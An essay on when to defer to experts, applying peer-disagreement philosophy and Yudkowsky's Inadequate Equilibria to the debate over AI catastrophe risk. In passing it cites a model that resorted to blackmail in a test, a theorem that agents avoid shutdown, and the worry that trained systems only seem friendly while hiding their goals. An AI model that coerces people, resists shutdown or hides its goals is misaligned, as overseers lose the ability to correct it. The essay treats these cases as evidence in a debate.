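Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when to trust one's own judgment over that of experts. He asks what would happen to someone who noticed the experts' mistake. Anyone who can tell that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, which raises the price, so amateurs should not expect to beat the stock market. But people who notice that a central bank has the wrong policy usually can't get the policy changed, and the officials in charge may gain little by admitting their mistake.

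Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. From reading economics blogs, he concluded that it was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. The Bank changed its policy under a new governor in 2013, and he reports that the economy then grew by 2.3% after a trend of decline.

That is weak evidence that he was right. Japan's economy had also grown in 2010 and 2012, and it almost stopped growing in 2014. He was also siding with one group of economists over another, rather than setting his own judgment against all of them. Scott Sumner, one of that group's best-known bloggers, was more modest about his opinions. Lewis quotes him as saying that economists like him should argue for their own views but carry out the consensus policy if they became dictators.

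In 2011 an AI researcher who studied the risk of catastrophe could expect little reward and some ridicule. Someone applying Yudkowsky's method would therefore correctly expect the field to neglect the subject, which is a reason to discount the field's silence. But this doesn't show that the few people who did study the risk were right, because an outsider can quickly catch up with experts on a question they have ignored and still be mistaken.

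The method gives a different result for 2026. Researchers can now win funding and fame by demonstrating a danger, and a convincing refutation of the case for catastrophe would also attract much attention, so advocates can no longer dismiss disagreement as neglect of the subject. The method applies to AI safety organisations too, because one that found the risk to be negligible would have little reason to continue.

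Lewis has the impression that people known for being right when experts are wrong are like venture capitalists, in that their unusual opinions prove correct more often than chance but less than half the time. If he is right, such a person's warning is a good reason to investigate a claim but a poor reason to believe it.

Yudkowsky also thinks that correct but controversial ideas should win over some good scientists. In the discussion after Beckstead's essay, he wrote that it would be a "grave warning sign" if he could not convince any physicists of his views about AI. The general claim that AI could be dangerous passes this test, since physicists including Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark took the danger seriously. But the test is easy to pass, because some scientists were also persuaded by claims of cold fusion.

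### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers call a dispute like Adam and Beatrice's a "peer disagreement". Your peer on a question is someone as well informed about it as you are and as likely to answer it correctly.

David Christensen argued in 2007 that people should usually become less confident when a peer disagrees with them. In his example, two friends each work out in their heads what each person's share of a restaurant bill is. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, so he thinks both should become much less sure of their answers, including whichever did the sum correctly. But if one friend's answer were more than the whole bill, the other could safely ignore it.

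Thomas Kelly defended a more steadfast position in 2005. He argued that someone who has judged the evidence correctly can remain confident even when a peer judges it wrongly, because the evidence itself justifies the belief. This is close to screening off, but Kelly later moderated his view and held that both the original evidence and peers' opinions matter.

Kelly's early position is hard to use as advice, because people who have misjudged the evidence also think they have judged it correctly. Christensen's is easier to follow, as long as people can tell who their peers are.

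He says we have to judge how reliable someone is without relying on our side of the argument. Otherwise either friend could say, "I thought we were equally good at sums, but you got this one wrong, so we can't be." The friends can check each other's record on earlier restaurant bills, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes on which to compare Hinton's and LeCun's records. If each judged the other's reliability by the other's opinions about the goals of future AI and whether people can control it, neither would ever have to concede anything.

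An observer who sets aside the experts' opinions on AI risk can judge them only by their achievements in machine learning. Those achievements make them peers on how neural networks behave, but are little guide to how reliable they are on the rest of the argument.

Strong modesty also seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers who have studied disagreement reject it, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis makes an exception for modesty itself and concedes that this is inelegant.

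### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen wants people who warn of AI catastrophe to produce work that other experts can check. On the podcast *EconTalk* in 2023, he said that after about 20 years of serious discussion, he could not find a single formal model of how such a catastrophe would happen. People worried about climate change or Covid-19 had many models, and he invited those worried about AI to set out their assumptions and submit their work to peer review in the same way.

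Some peer-reviewed work of this kind exists. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many simplified environments, an agent does best under most goals by keeping its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

Neither Turner's theorem nor Jones's work is quite what Cowen asked for. The theorem is about perfect decision-makers, which trained neural networks are not. Jones has to assume a probability of extinction rather than estimate it. Carlsmith's six-step calculation comes closer, but its probabilities are his own judgments.

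A formal model is also only as good as its inputs. Epidemiologists can measure how fast a virus spreads, but nobody can measure how a superhuman AI behaves. Acemoglu's productivity forecast, though formal and published, has the same limit. No one has published a model showing that superhuman AI would be safe, either. Cowen could reply that the burden of proof is on people who predict an unprecedented disaster.

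His complaint is a good reason to distrust a probability near 100%, but it doesn't justify one near zero. A model can still help observers by showing what they have to dispute. In Chan and colleagues' model, for example, a rapid acceleration depends on whether the returns to research effort stay above 1.

### Is there a standard argument to answer?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics of AI risk claims have "no standard argument to respond to". They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work, and were replying to people who say the company's work will destroy the world. They chose to answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because it comes closest to a standard text, but found parables in it instead of the clear premises and testable predictions they wanted.

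A comment on *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* shortens MIRI's argument to three steps: people will build AI that is better than humans and pursues goals on its own, those goals will not match human goals closely enough, and the result will be some kind of doom. The commenter adds that it doesn't matter how fast AI improves or how it takes over.

Other people who worry about AI think that the speed of AI progress matters a great deal. In a discussion of *The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's position, one reader objected that AI systems about as good as people might exist for several years before vastly better ones. The better systems would then appear in a very different world, which would complicate the argument that they would take over. A defender of the text acknowledged that MIRI and its closest allies disagree on this point.

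Critics have a reasonable complaint, but they can deal with it by naming the version of the claim they reject. Refuting Yudkowsky and Soares does not refute Carlsmith, who gives a much lower probability of catastrophe. Likewise, when someone criticises the strong claim, advocates can't defend it by switching to a more modest version.

The complaint that the theory can't be tested is more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training gives AI systems "alien" drives, and they cite a chatbot that praised Hitler and a model that resorted to blackmail in a test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, reply that antisemitism and blackmail are all too human. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because developers train these systems to seem friendly whatever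 their real goals are. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that no observation could count against the theory.

Some readers of the essay defended the theory. One argued that some dangerous behaviour would appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers provoke it in weaker ones, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another pointed out that a superintelligent human would also be dangerous, so giving AI systems human drives isn't very reassuring.

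Friendly behaviour alone is weak evidence for either side. If a system trained to be friendly would act that way whether or not its goals were safe, its friendliness has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu compare suspecting a friendly system of having unsafe goals to wondering whether a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned, but we have long experience of colleagues and their motives, and very little of highly capable AI. Their criticism still counts against the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, because if a theory fits both good and bad behaviour, neither is evidence for that claim.

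Mechanize's founders presumably want the danger to be small, since their business is built on AI. That would matter if they had only stated an opinion, but they also gave reasons, and readers can assess most of those without trusting them.

### One opinion, counted several times

If Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and Adam doesn't, she will say 60% and he will still say 80%. Charlie looks at the same tree and thinks there is a 40% chance it is an oak. He averages his own 40% with their figures and gets 60%. But Beatrice's 60% already includes half of Adam's opinion, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. The average of their three original estimates is only 53%.

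The error can grow quickly in a larger group. Suppose one influential writer puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, while nine readers would each say 10% based on the arguments alone. If each reader moves halfway towards the writer, they will each say 45%. The average in a survey of all ten would then be 48.5%, although their own assessments average 17%. Deference can also pull the average down, as when nine worried researchers defer to an eminent colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary.

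Lewis thinks something like this happens among effective altruists and on forums like Less Wrong, where people readily dismiss outside experts but defer to a few admired thinkers. When such communities seem to agree about AI, observers should find out how many members reached their estimates independently.

As a remedy, he suggests giving two figures. Beatrice can say that the tree is 40% likely to be an oak "by my lights" but 60% likely "all things considered". Other people need the first figure when they combine opinions, and she should use the second if she has to bet. Hinton did this when he gave his own impression of the risk separately from his usual 10% to 20%.

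The two figures can't completely remove other people's influence. Someone who learned about AI risk entirely from Yudkowsky may assess the arguments alone, but Yudkowsky still chose which ones.

Giving both figures also lets people explore an unpopular idea without betting on it. Lewis points out that a community in which everyone deferred would never discover anything. A researcher in 2011 could have said that the arguments for AI risk looked strong to them, but that their colleagues' lack of concern made them doubt their own judgment. If such researchers had reported only their final, less worried opinion, or said nothing, their colleagues would have had even less reason to investigate the danger.
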